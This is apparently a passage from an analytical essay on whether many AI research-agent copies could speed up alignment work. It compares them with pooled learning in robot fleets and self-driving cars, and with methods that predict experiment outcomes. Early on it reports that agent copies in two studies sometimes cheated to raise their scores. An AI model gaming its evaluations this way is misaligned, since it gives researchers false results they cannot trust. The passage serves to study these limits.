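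The claim is even weaker for larger models. Chen and colleagues also had teams of 12 copies work for a week on two open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each copy had eight H100s. The score in this table is the percentage of the safety gap closed across ten failures, with a deduction for any failure that didn't improve.

| Model | 2 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
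| 32 billion parameters | 11.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| 72 billion parameters | 4.2 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

After two hours, the team working on the smaller model had reached half of its final score, while the team working on the larger model had reached only a ninth. Each copy submitted a new version every 5.9 hours on average for the smaller model and every 8.9 hours for the larger one. At that pace, each of a thousand copies would submit about once in a working day. The larger model's score stopped improving after three days, despite another 112 submissions, so extra results don't always help even when there is time to use them.

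Neither study measured how many months of human research the copies replaced. To measure that, researchers would have to let people work until they matched the copies' scores, or at least track their progress for much longer than a week.

Even if thousands of copies could produce the results in time, the developer would need to know which results to believe. Copies in both studies sometimes cheated to raise their scores, and a false result on a shared forum can mislead every copy that builds on it. Honest mistakes are also a problem because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues, copies of one model will tend to make the same ones.

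People would struggle to check so much work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. Chen and colleagues made their copies write a short paper on each method before testing it, which makes the work easier to follow. But if each paper took ten minutes to read, one person would need about four months of full-time work to read 4,000 of them.

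## What robot fleets show about pooled experience

The cloth and the robot's arms limit how fast a robot can fold a shirt, however quickly its software runs. Developers who want more results per day have to add robots, just as an AI company with week-long training runs has to run more of them in parallel. Robotics researchers have been pooling results from several machines for about ten years, and some have measured what the extra machines add.

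Simulators only partly overcome the physical limit. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three AI coding agents wrote programs to make a robot push a T-shaped block into place. All three succeeded in a simulator, but two failed with a real robot, because friction and the arm's movements vary between attempts.

### Grasping arms and office robots

*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at Google that ran 6 to 14 robot arms at a time. In two months, the arms tried to pick up objects over 800,000 times. One arm working at the same pace would have needed 12 to 28 months.

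All the attempts trained a single neural network, which uses a camera image to estimate the chance that a possible gripper movement will end in a successful grasp. The program chooses a movement by scoring 64 random candidates, keeping the best six, sampling 64 more around those, and then repeating the selection and sampling once more. It makes a new choice two to five times a second, so the arm can correct a poor approach halfway through. Levine and colleagues found that this method worked on objects the arms had never handled and succeeded more often than the other methods they tried.

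Two years later, seven robot arms at Google successfully grasped unfamiliar objects 96 per cent of the time. Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, collected 580,000 grasps over several weeks, using about 1,000 different objects. Collecting a new set of grasps after every change to the network would have taken far too long, so they chose a learning method that can reuse attempts from earlier versions. Every arm sent its attempts to a shared store. A thousand programs kept recalculating how good each stored movement had been, and ten others used the results to update the network. Training took up to 15 million updates, about 26 for every grasp, so the researchers used computing power to learn more from each physical attempt.

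We can't tell from these totals how much each extra arm helped. In *Collective Robot Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Asynchronous Guided Policy Search*, Yahya, Li and colleagues (2016) worked on a smaller scale and directly compared one robot learning to open doors with four that shared their experience. The four learned faster, made better use of their time, and coped better with new conditions.

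Outside the laboratory, robots can gain experience much more slowly. *Deep RL at Scale* (2023) describes 23 mobile robots that sorted rubbish and recycling in three office buildings. Their experiments over 24 months produced a training set of 9,527 hours. If all 23 robots were available throughout, each added an average of only about 17 hours a month.

### Learning on the job

Most recent robots start with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train it on a large collection of demonstrations, then improve it with the robot's own attempts. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, did this in 2025 with π\*0.6, which also learns from people's corrections. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says this brought large gains on individual tasks. But the model adapts slowly, because the developers collect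 a set of attempts and retrain it before sending it back to the robots.

*SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes a system that removes most of this delay. Each robot uploads an attempt as soon as it ends, a central computer trains the model continuously, and the robots usually receive the new version within seconds or tens of seconds. AgiBot tried this with two existing learning methods, one of them from π\*0.6. With either method, the robots succeeded more often than without the system and typically completed about twice as many attempts an hour.

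Practice also taught the robots more than extra demonstrations did. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised one model's success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent, while three hours of practice raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 per cent. The people giving demonstrations couldn't anticipate the particular mistakes this model would make. That fits Sourbut's view that expert records can't replace fresh experience, though these robots were learning movements, not research taste.

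Wang and colleagues used 16 robots to improve one shared model on eight tasks, from restocking shelves to making tea. Its average score was 0.76 after training on demonstrations, 0.88 after further training on stored attempts, and 0.95 after four hours of practice by the fleet. Tea-making and the other long tasks take three to five minutes, so the three robots practising each one had time for at most 240 attempts, compared with hundreds of thousands of grasps in the Google studies. The tasks and methods are too different for an exact comparison, but a model with broad earlier training needs far fewer attempts to learn something new. Earlier training also affects the final result, since models in the SOP tests that started with more demonstrations were still ahead after practice.

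### More robots for the same number of hours

AgiBot also varied the number of robots while keeping the time fixed at three hours. The last column is the number of robots multiplied by the time they took to reach the target.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% | Speed-up | Robot-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 1 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 1.4 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 2.4 | 287 |

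*SOP* calls this scaling near-linear, which is generous. Four robots reached the same success rate 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 65 per cent more total robot time. The measurements are also too rough to extrapolate from. By Amdahl's law, the result for two robots implies that no fleet could be more than 2.2 times as fast as one robot, but four robots were 2.4 times as fast.

In October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger test, in which fleets of 4 to 96 robots learned to pack a phone and its accessories into a box, a task that takes two to three minutes. After each attempt, an operator marked it as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Successful attempts went into a shared store. When a robot failed, the program searched the store for attempts that had passed through a situation similar to the last few seconds before the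 failure. It then gave the shared model more practice at imitating the matching parts of those attempts, which could come from other robots.

Each robot collected data for the same amount of time, regardless of fleet size. Yu and colleagues then tested the models on two robots that had supplied none of the data.

| Robots in training | Success rate | Failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 79.2% | 25 |
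| 4 | 50.8% | 59 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 35 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 16 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 9 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 6 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 2 |

With four or eight robots, practice made the model worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that the small fleets had too few successes to cover all the situations in which the robots failed. The number of robots needed depended on the task. On a phone-charging task, practice with two robots lowered the success rate from 60 to 40 per cent, but practice with four raised it to 90 per cent, and practice with 16 raised it to 97.5 per cent.

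The gains in phone packing beyond 32 robots are too small to be certain. Researchers would need about 450 trials of each model to reliably distinguish a 95 per cent success rate from 98.3 per cent, and this test had 120. The larger fleets also had more chips for training, because the researchers added a training process for every four robots.

The study also leaves open whether a small fleet could have caught up by working longer. Eight robots would have needed 12 times as long to collect as many attempts as 96, but they would have made most of those attempts with a model that had already learned from earlier ones, so they might have done better than the 96.

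The models trained with the largest fleets succeeded more often than the average human operator on all five tasks, by a mean of 16.7 percentage points. The six operators, who worked the robots by remote control, packed the phone correctly 75 per cent of the time, with individual scores from 25 to 95 per cent. The result gives Davidson's side an example of pooled practice overtaking human skill within a working day, although remote control is awkward for people.

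### Eight research agents with eight robots

The fleets described so far pooled recordings of their attempts. In ENPIRE, released in June 2026, AI agents do the robotics research and pool their ideas. The system has eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, a graphics chip and a coding agent.

Before the research starts, agents write programs that reset the scene after each attempt and check whether the attempt succeeded. The agents work from a few minutes of example videos, and people check the results. This takes human effort only once per task. To save time, the reset program can return the robot to the start of the hardest step. For example, in a task that involves putting a pin into a hole 4 millimetres wide, each attempt begins with the pin already above the hole.

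Each agent then tries to improve the robot's performance in its own way. It can read research papers, rewrite the training code, collect new attempts and change the learning method. The agents share their work through Git, a system for tracking versions of code. They are instructed to watch one another's versions and publish their own, and they copy or merge whatever has worked elsewhere. In the instructions that Xiao and colleagues reproduce, the goal is 50 successful episodes in a row, and a robot may retry several times within an episode.

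| Task | One agent and robot | Eight agents and robots | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | About 2.5 |
| Inserting a pin | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | At least 2.25 |

With eight times the robots and agents, the research went only about two and a half times as fast. By Amdahl's law, this means that adding robots and agents didn't shorten roughly a third of the original time, and no number of them could make the research much more than three times as fast. Part of that third may come from the goal, because if an agent runs the 50 episodes on its own robot, the check takes as long in a team of eight as it does alone.

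As the team grew, the robots also spent a smaller share of their time working. Xiao and colleagues found that agents in larger teams spent more time summarising one another's work and less time running experiments. If each agent summarises the work of every other agent, a team of four has 12 summaries to keep up to date and a team of eight has 56.

Token use followed the same pattern. With up to four agents, the number of tokens used per minute grew roughly in proportion to team size. With eight, it was well above proportional, at more than eight times the rate of a single agent. The eight agents finished the pin task in less than half the time one agent took, but they probably used at least three times as many tokens in total.

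A single agent didn't keep its robot busy either, because the robot stood idle while the agent read logs, wrote code, fixed faults or waited for the language model to reply. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, by contrast, the agent spent about 90 per cent of the time waiting for chips and training runs. When an experiment is short, the agent's thinking takes up more of the cycle, so a faster model might have helped ENPIRE more than extra robots.

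Only a few ideas made much difference. In one run on the pin task, the agents tried more than 70 ideas. The best one kept the robot's behaviour close to the demonstrations while it learned, and raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Two later improvements added 0.9 and 1.3 points. When agents share their work, they can all benefit from a big improvement that one of them finds, which is a good reason to run several even if most of their experiments don't help.

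The agents could also pass on in writing what they had learned. After the pin task, they wrote a summary of how their methods had developed. Xiao and colleagues gave this summary, but none of the earlier data or trained models, to new agents starting on a harder job, fitting a graphics card into its socket. The new agents reached a high success rate, but the main results don't show how much longer they would have taken without it.

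### What made pooling easier or harder

Differences between the machines turned out to be useful. Google's arms started out identical, but their grippers wore down unevenly and their cameras pointed in slightly different directions. Levine and colleagues valued this variety because the network had to learn to track the gripper's movements on camera and couldn't rely on exact measurements of one arm.

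Training a model on corrections from a single robot can make it worse at controlling others. Yu and colleagues trained an earlier version of their model on people's corrections to one robot, then tested it on two others. Its success rate fell from 15.8 to 0.8 per cent at charging a phone and from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent at assembling a stool. With corrections from four robots, the rates were 59.2 and 80.0 per cent. The model had probably adapted to the quirks of one robot and one operator. Unlike robots, copies of a research agent don't wear down differently, which may be why Wen and colleagues had to give their copies different directions.

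More data doesn't help if the model practises the wrong parts of it. When Yu and colleagues turned off the search for relevant successes and let a 16-robot fleet practise all successes equally, the model's success rate at packing fell from 86.7 to 64.2 per cent, which was lower than before it had any practice.

The fleet lost far more time to resets than to breakdowns. During the 96-robot run, an average of 65 robots were working outside the lunch break. Breakdowns took up only 1.3 per cent of robot time, so most of the idle time came from resets, when people put the scene back in order, and other routine pauses. The need for human corrections may also limit the useful size of a fleet. With corrections, the success rate for assembling the stool was 80 per cent with four or eight robots but 63.3 per cent with 16, possibly because the operators couldn't watch so many at once.

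Waiting for the slowest robot would have been even worse. Yu and colleagues let each robot start its next attempt as soon as it was ready, and the fleet completed 9,834 attempts in a day. They calculated that the fleet would have completed only a third as many if it had waited for every robot to finish before each update. A few long pauses would have caused much of the loss, but even if every robot's pauses had been of typical length, the fleet would have lost 22 per cent of its attempts.

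Some failures affect many machines at once. Four robots stopped within two minutes of each other when their computers ran out of memory. A fleet becomes much more fragile if one fault forces every robot to restart. In that case,

**share of time available = 1 ÷ (1 + robots × faults per robot-hour × restart time in hours)**

The fleet had 0.0288 faults per robot-hour. If every fault had stopped all 96 robots for five minutes, the fleet would have been available 81 per cent of the time. With 1,024 robots, that would have fallen to 29 per cent. Yu and colleagues avoided this by restarting only the robot with the fault. But all the robots depend on the same model, so a bad update can make the whole fleet perform worse.

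The delay between collecting data and updating the robots also matters, but shorter isn't always better. With 16 robots, Yu and colleagues got the best result, 86.7 per cent success, by sending out a new model every 500 training steps. Success was 80.0 per cent with 1,500 steps between updates and 75.0 per cent with 100. They suggest that the robots may collect too little experience with each version if it changes too often. Wang and colleagues updated their robots every 50 steps with a different learning method, so the best interval probably depends on the method.

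### From grasps to training runs

The 96 robots could complete 9,834 attempts in a day because each attempt took about three minutes. If each attempt had been a training run lasting a day and a half, like Hugging Face's ablation, 96 eight-chip machines would have taken about five months to complete the same number.

A grasp is also easy to score. Kalashnikov and colleagues' robots dropped whatever they were holding and compared camera images from before and after to see whether an object had appeared. Longer tasks are harder to score. Wang and colleagues needed trained people to grade tea-making step by step, and ENPIRE's agents used two camera views to tell more reliably whether a zip tie had gone through its fastener. A change to a training recipe is harder to judge than any of these, because the gain may be smaller than the noise or disappear in a larger model.

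The robots keep doing the same task, so a successful attempt is still a good example hours later, whereas an ablation can go out of date as soon as the baseline changes.

Robots that share a model also combine their attempts automatically, while ENPIRE's agents had to read and merge one another's work. This may be why ENPIRE gained less from extra machines. AgiBot's result with four robots corresponds to about 0.64 for the economists' exponent λ, and ENPIRE's results with eight agents to about 0.4. At 0.64, a thousand workers would do the work of about 83, and at 0.4, about 16. Both are long extrapolations from a few measurements. ENPIRE's λ might also fall as the team grew, since even with eight agents, they were already spending more of their time reading one another's work.

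## What driving fleets show about rare events and pooled data

Developers of self-driving cars can pool experience from far more machines than the robotics researchers had. More than three million Teslas are on American roads, and people drive them over 30 billion miles a year, according to Tesla. Most of that driving teaches the company nothing new. The events it most needs to learn from, such as a car suddenly cutting across three lanes of a motorway, are so rare that a single car might go years without encountering one.

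### From an event on the road to an update

Tesla and the robotaxi company Waymo use the same basic cycle. The cars record what their sensors detect, and software picks out the unusual moments. Engineers retrain a central model on these moments, and each company sends the new version to all its cars.

At Tesla, some of the selection can happen inside the car. In *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, a patent application from his time at the company, Karpathy (2021) proposed adding a "trigger classifier" to the car's neural network. The classifier scores the network's intermediate results, and the score determines whether the car sends the data to Tesla for training, according to the abstract quoted by Electrek. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes an early example of the whole cycle, in which Tesla gathered tens of thousands of extra images of stop signs that its software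 had trouble recognising, retrained the software and sent it back to the cars.

Tesla has to select which data to collect because its cars produce far more than anyone could use. EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate full self driving*, an account of an October 2025 Tesla talk, puts the total at 500 years of driving data a day. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* states that its cars collect video clips for "fleet learning" only in limited scenarios, and that a clip may take up several megabytes.

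Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops for improving its driving model. In the inner loop, the model practises in a simulator while a second model, the Critic, helps judge its driving. The outer loop starts on real roads, where the Critic flags moments when a car drove poorly. Waymo generates better ways of handling those moments, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in the simulator. It releases the new version only after a safety review in which it compares the remaining risk with targets set in advance.

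Neither company says how long after an event it releases an update. AgiBot's robots usually received a new model within tens of seconds. A car company has good reason to be slower, because a bad update could cause crashes in many cities at once.

### How many miles it takes to measure a rare failure

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, researchers need enough miles to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

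**miles without a death = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), or about 3 ÷ p**

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to measure that rate to within 20 per cent. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

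Doubling the number of cars halves the wait, since each car can drive its share of the miles independently. The table uses the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports and the billion miles that, according to Teslarati (2026), Tesla owners drove with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the first 50 days of 2026. Tesla's software steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary.

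| Fleet | Time to drive 275 million miles | Time to drive 8.8 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 test cars driving non-stop | 12.5 years | 400 years |
| Waymo's robotaxis | 1.3 years | 42 years |
| Teslas with supervised self-driving | 2 weeks | 1.2 years |
| Manually driven Teslas in the US | 3 days | 3.5 months |

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009. Waymo now covers that distance in less than three days. Waymo reports that it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them. Waymo and Tesla accumulated their large mileages by putting the cars into service first.

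Some of the miles in the table are better evidence about self-driving than others. Manual driving supplies recordings of rare events but doesn't test the software, and in supervised driving a person may prevent a crash. In November 2026, Sina Auto reported that Teslas had driven more than 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) with driver assistance in use. Tesla's robotaxis had driven only 1 million miles without supervision by early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). In December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised ones. Tesla therefore has much more driving to learn from than Waymo, but much less evidence about how its cars behave on their own.

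Driving more miles also doesn't remove bias. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety submission to European regulators, reports fewer collisions with supervised self-driving than with manual driving on the same class of road. But Tesla acknowledges it can't adjust the comparison for weather, traffic or time of day. If owners switch the software on when driving is easy, the comparison will make it look safer than it is, and billions more miles will reduce the random error without correcting that bias.

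Researchers can get an answer sooner by counting a more common failure. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. Waymo drives that far in under four weeks. Over its 271.3 million miles, it had 3 such crashes, while it estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58. This is strong evidence on serious crashes as a group, though Waymo did the analysis itself, and weaker evidence on deaths alone, because the few remaining crashes could be unusually deadly. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, Koopman adds that a good average can hide particular risks, such as cars shifting danger from one group of road users to another.

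### What extra driving data adds

More miles also provide more training data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how Waymo's models improve as their size, data and computing power grow together. They trained 84 models on 5.6 million miles of human driving, about as far as Waymo's robotaxis now travel in ten days. Each model had to predict 11 seconds of movement by the cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a scene from the previous five seconds.

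With the best balance of model size and data for each amount of computing power C, the loss followed

**loss = a × C^b + constant**

where b is negative. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computing power, a developer should therefore make the model about 4.3 times as large and use about 2.8 times as many examples. Models with more training also failed less often in simulated driving, where a failure meant causing a collision or making much more or less progress than the human driver had.

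The constant in the formula means that the gains eventually run out. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this limit comes mainly from their data, though people's movements may also be partly unpredictable. They had cut each 30-second recording into overlapping examples, so many of the 541 million examples repeated much of the same information. They had also given the models only a simplified description of each scene.

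*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) suggests that the learning method can also cause a plateau. It compared a model that predicts a single path for the car with a diffusion model, which can generate many possible paths. The single-path model improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes, while the diffusion model kept improving at a steady rate up to the largest dataset. The datasets were far smaller than Waymo's, so the diffusion model might still level off with more data.

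Baniodeh and colleagues also measured the value of second-hand experience by training some models only on the movements of other road users, then testing them on predicting the movements of Waymo's own car. Every 10 miles of watching others were worth 2 to 3 miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. Sourbut and Davidson disagreed about a similar quantity, the share of colleagues' experience that a researcher absorbs. But the driving figure comes from predicting movements, using data recorded entirely by Waymo's own sensors, so it may not apply to other companies' cars, let alone to researchers.

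### Ordinary miles and rare ones

Most recorded driving is of common situations, such as going straight. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which left more of the computing for data. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a driving model must process many ordinary examples to learn the unusual ones.

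*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which adding rare scenarios improved a driving model more than adding randomly chosen ones. If an event happens once in 10 million miles, a developer needs about 10 billion miles of driving to record a thousand examples. That would take Waymo 48 years at its current pace, but Tesla's manually driven American cars cover that distance in four months. If a trigger reliably recognised the event, Tesla would have to upload only the thousand clips, which come to a few gigabytes of video.

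Waymo makes up for its smaller fleet with simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) puts its simulated driving at tens of billions of miles. Other vehicles in the simulator react when the simulated car brakes or swerves, whereas in a replayed recording they would carry on as before. Engineers can also change the weather or the time of day, so one recorded event can yield many different tests.

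All this depends on the simulator being realistic. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, another self-driving company, gave its simulator a realism score of 99.7 per cent using its own test. Other companies don't share similar measurements, although Waymo says its simulator is the most realistic yet, based on internal benchmarks. Waymo also says that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace miles driven with the car fully in charge, because some new situations come up only when it is. Waymo has a commercial reason to emphasise this, since most of Tesla's self-driving miles are supervised, but ENPIRE's agents also did worse on a real robot than in a simulator.

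### Each update starts a new wait

Crash statistics describe the software that was driving at the time. If Waymo released a new version every month, each would drive about 17 million miles before being replaced. That is enough to compare its rate of serious crashes with the human rate, but only a sixteenth of the distance needed to compare death rates. Engineers can reuse some evidence from older versions if they can show that the new one behaves the same way in most situations, but a change that fixes one problem may cause another.

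A larger fleet shortens only part of this cycle. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million miles, and a company wants 95 per cent confidence that its fix has made the failure rarer. It needs 30 million miles without a repeat, which would take Waymo seven and a half weeks and Tesla's supervised cars a day and a half. If retraining, simulation and the safety review take another month, Waymo would complete about 4 cycles a year and Tesla about 11. Tesla's supervised cars drive 35 times as many miles as Waymo's, but Tesla would complete fewer than three times as many cycles. No fleet could complete more than 12 a year, because the other steps take a month each time.

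The wait also grows as the cars improve. If they caused a tenth as many deaths as human drivers, researchers would need 88 billion miles of driving to measure the rate to within 20 per cent. That would take Waymo's current fleet more than 400 years.

### Free miles and costly experiments

Driving data are a by-product of journeys people wanted to make anyway. Tesla pays to transmit, store and label the clips, but its customers pay for the cars and do the driving. Customers rarely pay for a research agent's experiments. Hugging Face's standard ablation takes about 288 chip-hours, which would cost about $580 at the price SkyPilot quotes, so a million of them would cost $580 million. An AI company gets some results free from training the models it sells, but it trains few of those a year.

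The comparison works better for failures in AI systems that are already in use. If an agent misbehaves once in a million tasks, a company with millions of customers could look for the failure in the tasks they ordinarily give the agent, much as Waymo's Critic looks for problems in Waymo's driving. The company would not have to pay for a million test runs, but its customers would bear the consequences of the failures.

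For most research, however, an agent has to decide which experiments are worth running before it sees their results, whereas Tesla's triggers pick out informative moments after they have happened, from driving that would have taken place anyway.

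## Predicting results instead of running experiments

A research agent that could tell in advance which experiments were worth running would need to run far fewer. An outcome predictor is a model that estimates an experiment's result without running it, or from only part of the run. With a good predictor, copies of the agent could get more useful results from the same chips and sometimes move on without waiting for a run.

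Even a fairly inaccurate predictor could save many experiments. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a predictor accounts for half of the variation in their results. If an agent uses it to score 100 ideas and runs only the one with the highest score, that idea will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one. Without the predictor, the agent would have to run 16 ideas and keep the best to do as well.

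### Stopping weak runs early

Researchers already make predictions of this kind when they stop a run that is going badly. A procedure called successive halving does this systematically. It trains many candidates for a short time, drops the worst, trains the rest for longer, and repeats this until one is left. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) gives a schedule for 81 candidates that keeps a third of them at each stage rather than half. The schedule measures training in units of any fixed size, such as one pass through the data.

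| Candidates | Each trained up to | Extra training in this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 unit | 81 units |
| 27 | 3 units | 54 units |
| 9 | 9 units | 54 units |
| 3 | 27 units | 54 units |
| 1 | 81 units | 54 units |

If each run can resume where it stopped, the search takes 297 units of training. Training all 81 candidates to the end would take 6,561 units, 22 times as much. But the winner still has to train for its full 81 units, so a laboratory with 81 machines would wait as long for a fully trained winner as if it had stopped no runs early. Most of its machines would be free for other work, though, so in the long run it could screen 22 times as many candidates.

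A laboratory with only one machine would get its winner 22 times sooner, because it would otherwise have to run every candidate in full, one after another. So early stopping mainly helps when chips are scarce, though it also rules out two-thirds of the candidates after only one unit.

The stages can add delays if one slow run holds up all the others. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by promoting a run as soon as it ranks in the top third of the results so far. With enough machines and resumable runs, the method produces a fully trained winner in no more time than one full run takes. It mistakenly promotes only about 100 of the first 10,000 runs.

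A bigger danger is stopping a run that improves slowly at first but would have finished ahead. Researchers can safely rank two runs once each run's loss differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final losses. If the final losses will be 2.50 and 2.52, each run has to be within 0.01 of its final loss, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen. Hyperband hedges by trying several schedules, from one that starts 81 candidates with one unit of training each to one that trains five candidates in full. On three datasets of small images, it found good settings with less than a twentieth of the training that random search needed.

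Language models have an extra complication, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. According to *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), one training algorithm can lead while the rate is high and then lose to another that benefits more from the final drop. A researcher who compares them halfway through training may pick the wrong one.

### Extending a training curve

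Instead of assuming that the current leader will win, a researcher can estimate where each curve is heading. The usual approach is to fit a formula such as

**loss = L₀ + A ÷ D^γ**

where D is the amount of training data so far and L₀ is the level that the loss approaches. If the loss is 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25 after one, two and four billion tokens, its distance from 2.0 is halving with each doubling of the data, so the formula predicts 2.125 after eight billion.

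*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) tests this on a model with two billion parameters. Formulas fitted to the first 120 billion tokens closely predicted the loss at 200 billion for three of four learning rates. The fourth rate was so low that the loss curve had not yet begun to flatten, and the formula predicted too steep a fall.

Researchers can spend less time waiting if they can predict the results of long training runs from short ones. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) describes a way to choose the length of the "warmup", the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Three runs of up to 20,000 updates were enough to choose a length for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 updates. On average, the chosen lengths gave a loss 0.0028 worse than the best option tried, compared with 0.0093 worse for a single fixed length.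 But this is one well-behaved setting, and the method works only if the short runs already contain the information needed.

Newer predictors learn the usual shape of learning curves from past runs. LC-PFN is a neural network trained to extend learning curves. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes a statistical model built from earlier curves. This model beat both LC-PFN and simple formulas on 35 datasets, especially when little of the new curve was available. NeuNeu, the predictor in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), forecasts how well a language model will do on tests later in training. Its errors stayed low even for distant forecasts and were much lower than those of the curve-fitting methods.

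Some of these predictors did worse in a broader comparison. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and had each forecaster predict the rest of a run from its first 20 per cent. Language models also read the run's settings, description and code. A forecaster scores 0 if it does no better than repeating the last value and 1 if it is perfect, so a score of 0.66 means it removed about two-thirds of the error.

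| Type of run | Best language model | LC-PFN or best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs that individual users had shared online | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, the language models had little advantage over LC-PFN, which gets no description of the experiment. They were much better on the noisy rewards of reinforcement learning, partly because they could read what the run was meant to achieve. NeuNeu scored only 0.35 on pretraining and 0.15 on fine-tuning, though it was trained on runs from a different source. NCPL, another numerical predictor, scored 0.79 when it had been trained on other runs from the same set of experiments and 0.28 when it hadn't.

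The language models could also predict an effect that the early curves didn't show. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network. The freeze began after the first 20 per cent of training, which was the only part observed, so it didn't affect the early curves. Given a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both picked the better run in all 36 pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

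Zhao and colleagues also replayed ten sets of pretraining experiments to see how much computing such forecasts would save. After 20 per cent of training, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run from each set to continue. On average, the chosen run's final loss was very close to the best in its set, and this approach took about two-thirds less training than finishing every run. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were no better a guide than the runs' current scores. As with successive halving, the chosen run still had to be trained to the end.

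Predicting which runs would fail was harder still. With one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor caught 41 per cent of the runs that were about to fail. Language models did no better than a simple statistical program.

For a frontier model, researchers may not know which number to predict. *No Second Run* (2026) describes a team that trained a 30-billion-parameter model over three months. The team's real aim was a model that would improve a lot in later training, which no single test score measures. It stopped two pilot runs after one and three trillion tokens, and used them to find faults rather than to extrapolate the final score. At one trillion tokens, the average test score was 47.8 in the first pilot, 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The two pilots together used about a third as many tokens as the main run, so learning this way still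 took a lot of compute.

### Choosing between ideas before any training

Unlike predictors that need part of a run, language models can judge an idea from its description, before anyone has written the code or started training. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two methods from the same paper and asked which had done better on most of the paper's tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs, let it search older papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs that included newer ideas. It was right 77 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time without the training.

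They then compared the model with 25 experts on 45 harder pairs about language models. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the model was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). With so few pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the human score to 60 per cent.

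Researchers usually report that their new method beats older ones, so a predictor could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer. However, the model tended to favour complex and specialised ideas, and its accuracy fell to about 61 per cent when those ideas lost.

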